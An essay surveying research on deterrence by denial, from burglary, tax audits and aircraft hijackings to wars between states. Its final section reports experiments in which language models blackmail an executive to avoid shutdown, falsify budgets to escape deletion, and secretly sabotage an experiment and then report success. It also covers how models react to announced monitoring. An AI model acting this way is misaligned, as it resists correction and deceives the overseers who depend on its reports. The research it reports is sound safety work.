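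Police can also deter crime without arresting anyone. Nagin calls officers "apprehension agents" when they catch people after a crime and "sentinels" when their presence stops a crime from starting. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. This makes arrest rates a misleading measure of risk. If burglars choose only houses with a 5% risk of arrest and avoid those with a 50% risk, police will make arrests for 5% of burglaries, even though the risk at the avoided houses is ten times as high.

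An officer outside a shop makes a robbery more likely to fail and the robber more likely to be arrested. Police presence therefore works partly through deterrence by denial, and it isn't clear how much of the effect would remain if the officer could only identify the robber afterwards.

### How settled the finding is

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, overstates the finding in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". No study can measure the effect of certainty on its own, because being caught always has some consequence, even if it is only embarrassment.

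Mears and Stafford (2026) argue in *Deterrence* that a study of longer sentences measures their effect only at the certainty and speed of punishment that already exist where the study was done. Severity might matter much more once the chance of capture passes some threshold, and most research doesn't test for this. They conclude that little is known about how much legal punishment deters crime, or under what conditions. They also recommend rewarding lawful behaviour, which amounts to raising people's fallback value.

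Another recent review, *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025), identifies 13 ways punishment could affect crime, five that reduce it and eight that increase it. It finds the evidence on many of them mixed or inconclusive. Simple comparisons can also mislead. In the Pathways study, young people sent to institutions averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, against 0.63 for those on probation. The difference essentially disappeared once researchers matched young people with similar backgrounds. Longer stays did not reduce offending.

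These criticisms weaken the general claim that certainty matters more than severity. They weaken less the two practical findings behind it, that more visible police reduce crime and that lengthening already long sentences adds little deterrence. The Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* likewise finds no robust evidence that harsher sentences deter more.

Authorities can also try to correct people's ignorance of the risks by telling them directly. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called gang members to meetings and warned them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 evaluations of this approach, found 23% less crime in the groups that received it than in comparison groups. It's hard to tell how much of this came from the warning, because these programmes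 also change enforcement and often involve the local community. Nagin notes that later assessments of some early programmes found much smaller effects than the first reports did.

### What burglars look for

Survey respondents estimate their chance of arrest as a number, but burglars may never think in numbers. For *Burglars on the Job* (1994), the criminologists Richard Wright and Scott Decker interviewed 105 active residential burglars in St. Louis. They recruited the burglars through street contacts because those in prison may be less careful or less lucky than those at large. They also took 70 of the burglars back to houses they had recently burgled and asked them to explain what they had done.

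Most of the burglars had decided to burgle because they needed cash quickly, often for drugs, drink or partying. They did little detailed planning, though many already had a house in mind because they had watched it or knew the people who lived there. They judged a house by what they could see, such as signs of valuables inside, a door hidden from the neighbours, a dog or an alarm. They cared most about whether anyone was at home, and about nine in ten said they always avoided a house they believed to be occupied. Many tried not to think about getting caught.

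These interviews help explain how burglars can be impulsive and still respond to risk. A burglar who never thinks about the likely prison sentence may walk past a house because a car is in the drive. Something visible at the door will have more effect on such a person than security that depends on them working out a distant consequence.

Interviews with burglars can't show how many burglaries the car or the alarm prevents. People may describe their choices as more careful than they were, and someone who claims to avoid alarms may never have seen one on a house full of valuables. A study of active burglars also leaves out people who considered burglary and decided against it. Deterrence affected those people most, and their reasons may be quite different from those of active burglars.

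### Telling taxpayers about an audit

Tax authorities can test beliefs about detection much more cleanly than interviewers can, because their results don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They can choose taxpayers at random, warn them of an audit and compare their returns with those of people who got no warning. Researchers have also told language models the odds of an audit, but the models, unlike the taxpayers, had no money of their own at stake.

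Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran such a trial with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority first audited a random half of them thoroughly and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent some a letter saying that they would certainly be audited and others a letter saying that half of their group would be. The letters led people to report more income, and the letter announcing a certain audit had the larger effect. Having been audited the year before also led people to report more.

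The letters and earlier audits changed only the income that people reported themselves. Evasion was close to zero on wages and interest, which Danish employers and banks report directly to the tax authority, but substantial on income that nobody else reported. Few Danes try to hide their wages, probably because they already expect the attempt to fail, and a warning can add little to that expectation.

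*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) reports an experiment in which Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers in 1995 to say it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Those with low and middle incomes reported owing more tax than a comparison group that got no letter. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade, such as those with income from a farm or their own business. But the tax reported by high-income taxpayers who got the letter fell sharply relative to the comparison group.

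The researchers suggest that wealthy taxpayers may see an audit as a negotiation. An auditor may not find the true figure, so a taxpayer who expects an audit may report a low figure as an opening offer. Some may also have hired advisers who found more deductions. The size of the fall is uncertain because high-income taxpayers were only part of the sample and their incomes can vary a lot from year to year.

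A warning that people will be inspected works only if they also believe the inspection could catch them. Suppose a letter convinces taxpayers that they will certainly be audited, when they had thought the chance was 5%. A taxpayer who thinks an auditor would find a hidden payment only one time in ten would see the chance of detection rise from 0.5% to 10%, and might still take the risk. One who expects the auditor to find everything would see it rise from 5% to 100%, and could be deterred.

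Companies in Ecuador believed a warning from the tax authority and still paid little extra tax. The authority compared the revenue that companies had declared with information from other sources, such as their customers, and notified those whose figures were too low. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found that companies that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, and tended to match the authority's estimate when the notice gave one. But they also raised their declared costs, which were harder to check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

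A company that added $100,000 in revenue would therefore add $96,000 in costs on average, so its taxable profit would rise by only $4,000. At a 25% tax rate, it would owe an extra $1,000 instead of $25,000. Some of the new costs may have been real, since a company that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them. But companies normally have good reason to declare genuine costs, which lower their tax, so they are unlikely to have forgotten nearly all of them.

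This is displacement within a single tax return. After receiving the notice, the companies corrected the figure that the authority could check and moved the evasion to one that it couldn't. An authority that looked only at declared revenue would have considered the programme a great success. Danish employees have much less room to do this, because employers report their wages and there are few other figures they could change to cancel out the tax. A partial check works best when people can't get the same gain by changing something left unchecked.

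## Attackers with strong motives: hijackers, armed groups and states

Most of the burglars and taxpayers in these studies wanted money, and few planned far ahead. A hijacker accepts a real chance of dying, and a government may prepare for a war for years. Attackers like these could be harder to deter because they want so badly to succeed, or because careful planning gives them better odds than ordinary offenders.

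### Screening and the fall in US hijackings

Hijackers seized or tried to seize US airliners 124 times between 1968 and 1972. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten more by the autumn of 1976.

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, asked how much of this fall was due to deterrence. The share of hijackers caught within a year rose from 15% in 1968 to 60% in 1972 and 100% from 1973. Landes estimated that without screening, and with no further rise in the chance of arrest, there would have been at least 41 more hijackings by the autumn of 1976 and possibly more than 60. Preventing each one cost between $3 million and $9 million, not counting passengers' time.

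US hijackings may also have fallen because a fad was ending, but the risk of capture seems to have mattered more. Landes used the number of hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. Halving that number in the peak years would have reduced US hijackings by 15% to 19%, while raising the average chance of arrest from 45% to 80% would have reduced them by 55% to 63%. The two explanations are hard to separate completely because other countries were also improving their security.

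By the end of 1972, before universal screening began, hijackers had stopped trying to parachute away with a ransom. In November 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper had collected $200,000, parachuted from the plane and disappeared. Seventeen others tried much the same over the next year or so, and all of them failed. Three died, and the eleven who went to prison got an average of 43 years. Cooper's escape had apparently made the odds look good, and it took many failures to correct that impression. A change that kept the aircraft's rear doors shut in flight also made jumping far more dangerous.

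Some hijackers were mentally ill. If they had ignored the odds of success, their share should have grown once other people gave up, but there is no sign that it did. Of the hijackers caught before 1973, 15 out of 60 went to mental institutions, compared with two out of 12 afterwards, although 12 people are too few to settle the question.

### Hijackers with political aims

Most of the American hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) looked separately at terrorists, defined by their political, economic, religious or social goals. They measured the time from each of 826 hijackings worldwide up to 1985 to the next attempt, and tested whether these gaps grew after new security measures.

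Metal detectors, police at US boarding checkpoints, and an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers all took effect within about a month in early 1973. Afterwards, the rate of new non-terrorist hijacking attempts was about 63% lower than the model predicted it would have been without these measures. The estimated fall for terrorist attempts was about 48%, which was not statistically significant.

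Dugan and colleagues' data don't justify their firm conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings. With only 123 terrorist cases, the result was compatible with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a sixth. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers could also easily be due to chance.

There is still good reason to expect terrorists to respond less. The official US statistics counted a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and avoided immediate death or arrest. A group that wants publicity may get it even if its members die or go to prison. Failure by the official definition is therefore not much worse for the group than success, so it would attempt a hijacking even with a low chance of success.

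The opposite was true of hijackers who wanted to live in Cuba, since arrest on arrival would defeat the purpose of their trip. After the Cuban government made hijacking a crime in October 1970, the rate of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third.

The measures also seem to have worked better when people knew about them. An order in January 1972 required US airlines to screen passengers more tightly by any of several methods, but it did not reduce hijackings of US flights. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers noticed the metal detectors more. Hijackers also seem to have paid attention to one another's results. New attempts came sooner after a run of successes, but not after a run of attempts that included failures. An earlier analysis by Robert Holden estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two further attempts on average, while failed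 ones led to no detectable increase.

### Whether terrorists moved to other attacks

A terrorist group that gives up hijacking can still kidnap a diplomat. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied this kind of displacement using quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They included several types of attack in one statistical model so they could see whether some rose when others fell.

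Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft and seven more assassinations. Threats and some attacks on diplomats also fell, so these three figures alone don't give the change in total terrorism. But a kidnapping or an assassination often did more harm than the hijacking it may have replaced. In an interview for Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders called the substitution one-for-one and said that defensive policies "do little to thwart terrorism".

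*Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a systematic review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), reached a similar result with a wider set of evaluations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime programmes, reports that the five relevant studies together showed about six fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no significant effect on the two combined. The evidence is thin, however. Lum and colleagues found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated a counterterrorism programme with even moderate rigour.

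It is also doubtful that the people who stopped hijacking planes were the ones who started kidnapping. Sandler's figures show an average of more than 16 hijackings per quarter worldwide before 1973, close to the total for hijackings of every kind. Only about 15% of the cases that Dugan and colleagues studied were terrorist. Someone who wanted to get to Havana had no reason to assassinate a diplomat instead. If terrorist hijackings hardly fell, as Dugan and colleagues believed, few terrorists were switching from hijacking to other attacks, and some of the rise in those attacks must have had another cause. If many terrorists did switch, the detectors must have deterred them from hijacking, so it is hard to accept both studies in full.

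A better test would follow only the groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. Models of this kind, using the Global Terrorism Database, suggest displacement for some types of attack, target and weapon, and diffusion of benefits for others. This mixed result fits the field studies of ordinary crime better than one-for-one substitution does.

The evidence from embassies is easier to interpret because the attackers' targets stayed the same. The United States began fortifying its embassies in October 1976, and attacks on its diplomatic sites fell from about eight per quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and military staff rose outside the protected compounds, where groups that wanted to kill American officials could still reach them.

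Attackers also found ways past the original obstacle. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes a return of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers used plastic guns and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. Determined attackers can also adapt quickly. Turkish officials quoted in *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) said that security staff at Istanbul's main airport at first turned away the men who attacked it in June 2016, and that the men then came back armed.

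Punishment doesn't appear to have worked better than barriers. The United States passed two tougher laws against terrorism in 1984, and Enders and Sandler found no lasting effect on attacks against American interests. Sandler explains that most of these attacks happened abroad, where the attackers had little reason to expect to be tried in an American court. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British targets rose for several months before returning to their old level.

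### Why failure is costly for an armed group

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many officials and scholars thought that terrorists could not be deterred. Trager quotes several of them in *Deterring Terrorism*, including the Bush administration, which stated that traditional deterrence "will not work against a terrorist enemy". *Global Counterterrorism* attributes this view to a mistaken belief that terrorist groups are irrational and suicidal, and have no territory or hierarchy that a state could threaten.

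That objection applies mainly to punishment. A bomber who is willing to die may still not want to die at a checkpoint without reaching the target. The bomber's leaders may care even more, because they have spent money and months of work on the operation and will lose someone they trained. A failed plot can also lead the police to other members.

Whether security prevents an attack or displaces it to another target depends heavily on how easily the group can replace trained people. Suppose a group has one team, and any attack would use it up. Success would be worth 10 to the group at a guarded embassy and 3 at a hotel. If the team has a 20% chance of success at the embassy and an 80% chance at the hotel, the attacks are worth 2 and 2.4 on average. A group that could easily replace the team, and so values keeping it at only 1, would attack the hotel. A group that could not replace it, and values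 keeping it at 2.5, would attack neither.

*Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, a RAND Corporation report (Morral and Jackson, 2009), calls this kind of displacement "risk transfer". The defender may value the new target highly too. Morral and Jackson think deterrence depends mainly on what terrorists believe they would gain and lose, and on how uncertain they are about both. A group that knows an attack on the embassy has a 20% chance of success can plan around that figure. If the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, the group may have to use time and people to get a better estimate, and those efforts can expose the plot.

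Morral and Jackson also distinguish strategic, operational and tactical deterrence by denial, which roughly mean discouraging a whole campaign, a particular plan, and the next step of an attack already under way. Security at one building can deter a plan or the next step of an attack without deterring the campaign.

In *Deterrence by Denial* (2021), edited by Wilner and Wenger, John Sawyer proposes calling this approach to terrorism "dissuasion by denial", because a guarded door changes what an attacker thinks is possible now, without any threat about the future.

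Martin Libicki, in the same volume, is much less hopeful about deterring cyberattacks by denial. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Deterrence by Denial* summarises his reasoning that attackers often can't tell how good a network's defences are until they try to get in. Most of their effort also goes into preparation, so when they are ready to strike, their confidence depends more on their own work than on the defences. Denial is weak here partly because a failed attempt takes little extra effort.

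An attacker who can try repeatedly may also accept poor odds. In 1984, the Irish Republican Army bombed a hotel in Brighton and narrowly failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. It said afterwards, "we have only to be lucky once". An organisation with a 5% chance of success each time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, provided it survives the first 19.

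The National Institute for Public Policy's *Summary Report of Deterrence and Non State Actors* (2021) examines conflicts between states and armed groups, such as the American campaigns against the Barbary pirates and British rule in Mesopotamia. In some of them, the group could still attack but refrained, at least for a time. The states used force as well as defences, so these cases are stronger evidence that armed groups can be deterred than that denial deters them. An article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* similarly criticises several chapters on states. The chapter on Israel, for example, describes better missile and civil defences but does not connect them to any enemy decision to abandon an attack.

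### The argument over states

The political scientist John Mearsheimer made a well-known case for deterrence by denial between states in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983). He argued that governments fear a long war of attrition, in which even the winner suffers heavy losses. They usually hold back if they expect one, and they are much more likely to attack if they see a way to win quickly.

Germany's decisions in 1939 and 1940 fit this argument. Hitler wanted to attack France in the autumn of 1939, but many German generals resisted because they expected a repeat of the stalemate of the First World War. Hitler postponed the attack many times, partly because of the weather. By the spring, the army had a new plan to send its tanks through the Ardennes forest and cut off the Allied forces in Belgium, and Germany attacked in May. The generals now saw a way round France's defences, although France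 hadn't become much weaker over the winter.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued against this kind of reasoning in *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989). They found that leaders often challenged strong and committed opponents because they felt unable to accept things as they were. This pressure to act might come from a rival's growing power or trouble at home. It also affected leaders' judgement, because people who badly need a plan to work tend to dismiss evidence that it will fail.

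If Lebow and Stein are right, desperation weakens denial in two ways. It lowers the fallback value, so leaders accept worse odds, and it makes them overestimate their odds. Stronger defences can still help, but a desperate attacker may need to see far more of them than a calm one would before being deterred.

### Egypt's decision in 1973

Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973 although it had little hope of defeating the Israeli army. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war and had a much better air force. Israeli intelligence officers believed Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to overcome this disadvantage.

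Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had reasons not to wait. Diplomacy had stalled, and the United States and the Soviet Union were improving their relations, so both were less likely to press for change. Keeping a huge army ready along the Suez Canal was expensive, and Egyptians were increasingly impatient. Sadat had called 1971 the year of decision, but nothing had been decided by the end of it.

But Egypt's army planned only to cross the canal and hold a strip of land on the other side, not to retake the whole of Sinai. It would stay within range of anti-aircraft missiles that would keep Israeli planes away. Sadat thought even a small foothold would break the diplomatic deadlock. In late 1972, he had dismissed the war minister, who opposed such a limited war and wanted to wait until the army was stronger.

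An invented example shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose Sadat valued recovering all of Sinai by force at 1, a secure foothold at 0.6 and defeat at 0, and that a full attack had a 5% chance of success and a limited one 50%. If he valued leaving things alone at 0.35, the full attack would need a chance of success above 35% to be worthwhile and the limited attack above 58%, so Egypt would attempt neither. If the worsening situation reduced that value to 0.2, these thresholds would fall to 20% and 33%, and only the limited attack would be worthwhile.

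On this reading, Egypt's worsening prospects help explain why it acted when it did, and its limited aim explains why its chances were better than they looked. The limited aim probably matters more. Egypt had been under pressure for years without trying to reconquer Sinai, and it went to war after adopting a plan that avoided Israel's main strengths. Israel's superiority may well have deterred the war that its intelligence officers expected, but they were wrong to assume that it would also deter a smaller one.

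The crossing succeeded with far fewer deaths than Egyptian planners had feared. A week later, Egypt pushed beyond the protection of its missiles to relieve pressure on its ally Syria and lost a large number of tanks. Israeli forces then crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. Even so, negotiations followed and Egypt recovered Sinai under the peace treaty of 1979. Sadat's decision to attack seems much more reckless if it is judged only by the fighting than if it is judged by the political result.

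Japan's worsening prospects explain more of its decision to attack the United States in 1941. In July, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil on which Japan's navy depended. Japanese leaders knew that they would probably lose a long war, but they were using up fuel every month they waited. The head of the navy's general staff compared the country to a patient who would die without a dangerous operation. Japan also hoped for a limited war, in which it would seize the oilfields of South-East Asia and then negotiate. That plan depended on the Americans giving up after Pearl Harbor, which was very unlikely.

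### Attacks that never happened

Histories of war include many cases like these because successful deterrence usually produces no war to study. Suppose strong defences deter 90 of 100 governments that would otherwise attack. A historian who studies the ten wars will see only governments that attacked despite the defences, and may conclude that poor odds don't deter. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal made this criticism of case studies in the same journal issue as Lebow and Stein's article.

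Landes met the same problem with hijackings. One method in the study measured the time between hijackings, so the better deterrence worked, the fewer hijackings there were to measure, and perfect deterrence would have left none. Landes therefore also counted the hijackings in each quarter, which made quarters without any part of the evidence. The counts were informative because hijackings had been so common before 1973, but nobody can make a similar comparison for an attack that has never happened.

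Counting every year without an attack as a success would overstate how well deterrence works, since most countries have no wish to invade their neighbours. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tried to avoid this by collecting 54 crises from 1900 to 1980 in which one state appeared to threaten another's ally or partner. They judged that deterrence had worked in 31. Lebow and Stein later examined the same crises and disputed most of the classifications, often because they saw no good evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack.

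Failed plots provide some of the missing evidence about terrorism. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) notes that many jihadist attacks against Americans in the United States fail or end when the authorities intervene, while the public mostly hears about the ones that go ahead. But the people behind the failed plots were not deterred, and those who considered an attack and dropped the idea are much harder to find.

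Investigators occasionally learn of such a decision. The US commission on the September 11 attacks reported that Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, had considered flying a plane into a nuclear plant near New York. The other pilots disliked the idea because restricted airspace would prevent practice flights and make the plane more likely to be shot down. Although these men were prepared to die, poor odds deterred them from this target, and they chose others.

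## Experiments on how language models respond to oversight and stakes

Researchers can test how the stated chance of getting caught affects the behavior of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They put a model in the same invented situation hundreds of times, change a sentence about that chance, and count how often the model does harm. Historians can't rerun events this way to see how a hijacker or a president would have responded to different odds.

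### Blackmail and the chance of an audit

The best-known situation of this kind comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. A model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learns from the messages that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the model could threaten to reveal the affair unless the executive cancels the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made this threat in 96% of runs.

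*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests whether the risk of an audit changes models' harmful behaviour. The researchers told three models in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) that the chance of an audit was 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance rose. The models also discussed the probability more in their written reasoning. In an early version of such a test in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader with an illegal tip and varied, among other things, its apparent risk of getting caught.

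The audit study is the most direct evidence that a model may do less harm when it expects somebody to check, but it doesn't show that the models held back because they expected to fail. A high chance of an audit could make the blackmail look likely to fail, but it could also deter by threatening punishment, since the audit might take place after the executive has already given in. The sentence about audits might also work as an instruction, because it implies that the company cares how the model behaves.

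Another result from the same study counts somewhat against that last explanation. The researchers told models that harmful behaviour would lead to layoffs in the engineering team, or to the deactivation of other copies of the model. Threats like these deter only a model that cares enough about the engineers or the other copies, but they also imply disapproval. They had no consistent effect, even though the models generally acknowledged the consequences.

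Wiser Human, an organisation that develops safeguards for AI agents, tested ideas from situational crime prevention on ten models in the blackmail scenario. The best measure cut the blackmail rate from 38.7% to 0.85%. Escalation channels, which give a model somewhere to take its objections, and reminders about company rules steered models towards safer actions. An escalation channel raises the fallback value by giving the model another way to get what it wants, but it doesn't make blackmail less likely to succeed. A reminder about the rules is harder to distinguish from an order.

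### What newer models do

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had reported substantial progress against blackmail in the original scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for other failures in newer models from six companies. In its simulations, some models secretly sabotaged research, helped a user conceal fraud, mislabelled records to influence later decisions, or coached people to disclose confidential information.

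In the sabotage scenario, a model has a reason to object to an experiment at an AI company. It has raised its concerns twice, and the project leader has told it that the decision is final. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the experiment openly would fail because its colleagues would restart it. It then secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions.

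This looks like displacement from an open act to a hidden one. Gemini expected open resistance to fail, and that seems to have changed its method but not its aim. CoCo-Q's quiet sabotage in Redwood Research's story is similar.

Secret sabotage was rare in the other models. Eleven of them together secretly intervened only once in 220 runs, although many blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures because they developed the scenario by testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might fail just as often in a scenario adjusted for it.

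### When the promise of review doesn't deter

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, tested five models on 400 workplace tasks, each designed to have an honest solution. They could add a long-term goal such as making itself hard to replace, a hint that encouraged the model to pursue it, pressure to succeed, or a statement about monitoring. With a goal and a light hint in place, telling models that people were monitoring their actions, but not their reasoning, slightly increased scheming in three of them:

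| Model | No monitoring | Actions monitored |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 81.9% |
| o1 | 70.9% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.1% | 68.6% |

The two remaining models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, schemed in nearly every run regardless of the monitoring. Telling models that people were also monitoring their reasoning left scheming rates about the same or slightly lower.

With 400 tasks, a five-point rise in one model could easily be chance, but similar rises in three models are less likely to be. Ruan and colleagues suggest that mentioning monitoring may make the conflict between the model and its overseers more noticeable. The statement about monitoring also told models that part of their activity was private, so it may have reassured them as much as it warned them.

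A bigger problem is how the study identified scheming. Another language model judged the runs, and in a comparison with human judgments it had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. Those figures can occur together only if the judge labelled every run in the sample as scheming, about one in six of them wrongly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise a run without scheming, so the absolute rates of scheming and small differences between conditions deserve little weight.

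A March 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues also found that promising review could backfire. In one scenario, a model analyses a budget and discovers that deleting itself would save the most money. It can report this honestly or falsify the figures. Under ordinary instructions, Gemini 3 Pro falsified them in 3% of runs, and no other model schemed in any of the study's four scenarios. Adding a passage from the instructions of a commercial browsing assistant raised Gemini's rate to 59%, and the researchers then varied its incentives with that passage in place.

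When the model no longer faced deletion, the rate fell from 59% to 3%. When its analysis was only one input among many, so that falsifying the figures might not change the decision, the rate fell to 7%. Both results fit the attempt threshold. Without the threat of deletion, the model has a better fallback and less to gain from lying. Lying is also less likely to succeed when the model has less influence over the decision.

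Oversight had a different effect. When the user promised to read the spreadsheet later, scheming rose by up to 25% under some combinations of incentives. The models' written reasoning suggested that the promise drew their attention to the opportunity to change the figures before the user read them. An agent estimating its chance of getting caught should have become more cautious.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tests actual barriers rather than announced ones. Six models received requests that would involve forbidden actions, such as retrieving private data, and in some runs software blocked those actions. The models attempted them about as often with the software as without it. The largest difference was 4.5 percentage points, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points.

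This is weak evidence against deterrence, because a model learned of the barrier only by running into it, and most runs were too short for it to use what it had learned. The software still prevented harm, reducing the share of runs in which a model disclosed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points. Instructions, by contrast, changed what the models attempted. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to check that each action was authorised, the share of runs in which it attempted nothing forbidden rose from 31% to 73%.

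Models' statements about deterrence are also a poor guide to whether it works on them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which drew on theories of crime to test models for cheating, the DeepSeek and Qwen models most often gave deterrence as their reason for refusing to cheat, but they didn't respond to a cue intended to deter them.

The promise of review therefore has no consistent effect on current models. Models that were told of possible review blackmailed much less often, but they schemed slightly more on workplace tasks and falsified budgets more often, sometimes by a larger margin. This may be because blackmail is flagrant, while an altered spreadsheet can pass as ordinary work. It may also be because the blackmail study told models how likely review was, while the others only mentioned that somebody would be watching or checking. The studies used different models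 and differ in too many other ways to tell which explanation is right.

### Twelve influences on behaviour

A much larger study tried to measure such influences side by side. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran 23 models through 11 simulated workplaces for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In more than 600,000 runs, they gave models a chance to do something that people wouldn't want, such as withholding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 factors independently of one another. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent with goals of its own:

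| Strategic factor | What changed | Effect on unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | The model had a stated goal | Clear increase |
| Goal conflict | People's goals differed from the model's | Clear increase |
| Threat | The model faced replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
| Reasoning privacy | People could or couldn't read its reasoning | Less consistent |
| Oversight | A person would review its actions | Weak and inconsistent |
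| Efficacy | The action would or wouldn't achieve its aim | Weak and inconsistent |

The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to consult people when unsure. Those instructions were among the strongest influences in the study.

According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the work, goal instructions and goal conflict each had an odds ratio of roughly 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to about 14%. This is a modest increase, far smaller than the swings in the budget scenario.

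Strategic factors accounted for about half of the explained changes in behaviour, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. The split depends on which 12 factors the researchers chose, so it isn't a general measure of how strategic models are. Strategic factors weren't clearly more or less important in more capable models, although these models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict. That sensitivity has an innocent explanation in some cases. For example, in one scenario, recent Claude models often failed to send an email the user had requested because they stopped to ask for clarification.

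These models don't behave much like calculating agents. A calculating agent should care a great deal about whether its action would work, but this made little difference to what the models did. In one scenario, a model could cover up cheating by copies of itself, even though a person was reviewing the same records and would probably notice. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' unwanted behaviour.

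They also caution that the clues about efficacy were often subtle, while messages about threats and conflicts could run to several paragraphs. A model that overlooked a clue would behave as if it didn't care about its odds of success.

Järviniemi's team was particularly careful about a problem that affects most of this research. Models seldom misbehave at first, so researchers adjust a scenario until they do. Suppose researchers start with a scenario in which a model faces deletion, then change the details until it misbehaves in 60% of runs. The misbehavior may depend on that exact combination of details. If the researchers then remove the threat of deletion, the rate will probably fall even if the model wasn't misbehaving to avoid deletion, because almost any change would have lowered it. Järviniemi's team limited this problem by making their adjustments on random mixtures of factors and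 models.

Hopman and colleagues found a near-zero rate at baseline, so they studied a combination of model and instructions chosen for its high rate. Part of the fall from 59% to 3% may therefore reflect how fragile that combination was. Taking away one file-editing tool also cut the rate from 59% to 7%, but taking away every tool left it at 63%, so the fall to 7% can't simply be credited to reduced opportunity.

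### Punishment among artificial agents

Punishment deters a model only if the model treats it as a loss. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict.

Models may also respond to punishment differently from people. In an experiment where players decide how many tokens to contribute, people gave about twelve more in the final round when punishment was possible. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that language models in the same game contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer tokens when punishment was possible. The models also punished the wrong players, so the result is better evidence of how they use punishment than of how they would respond to a fair system.

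When researchers ask a model to portray people, however, deterrence appears to work as textbooks describe. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a Qwen model simulated residents of several countries, and the rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the described punishment became more severe. The model has evidently learned how people are supposed to react to punishment. When a model writes about getting caught and then behaves well, it is therefore harder to tell whether it is weighing its own prospects or continuing a familiar story.

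### Training models to avoid gambles

Developers can safely use only small gambles to train models to be risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to pay such models for cooperating therefore depends on whether the models stay risk-averse when they could gain vastly more than in training.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to much higher ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it choices involving more resources than exist on Earth. Before training, it chose the safer option, labelled "cooperate", in about 2% of these high-stakes cases. After training on worked examples, it did so in about 70%. Two other training methods reached 52% and 39%.

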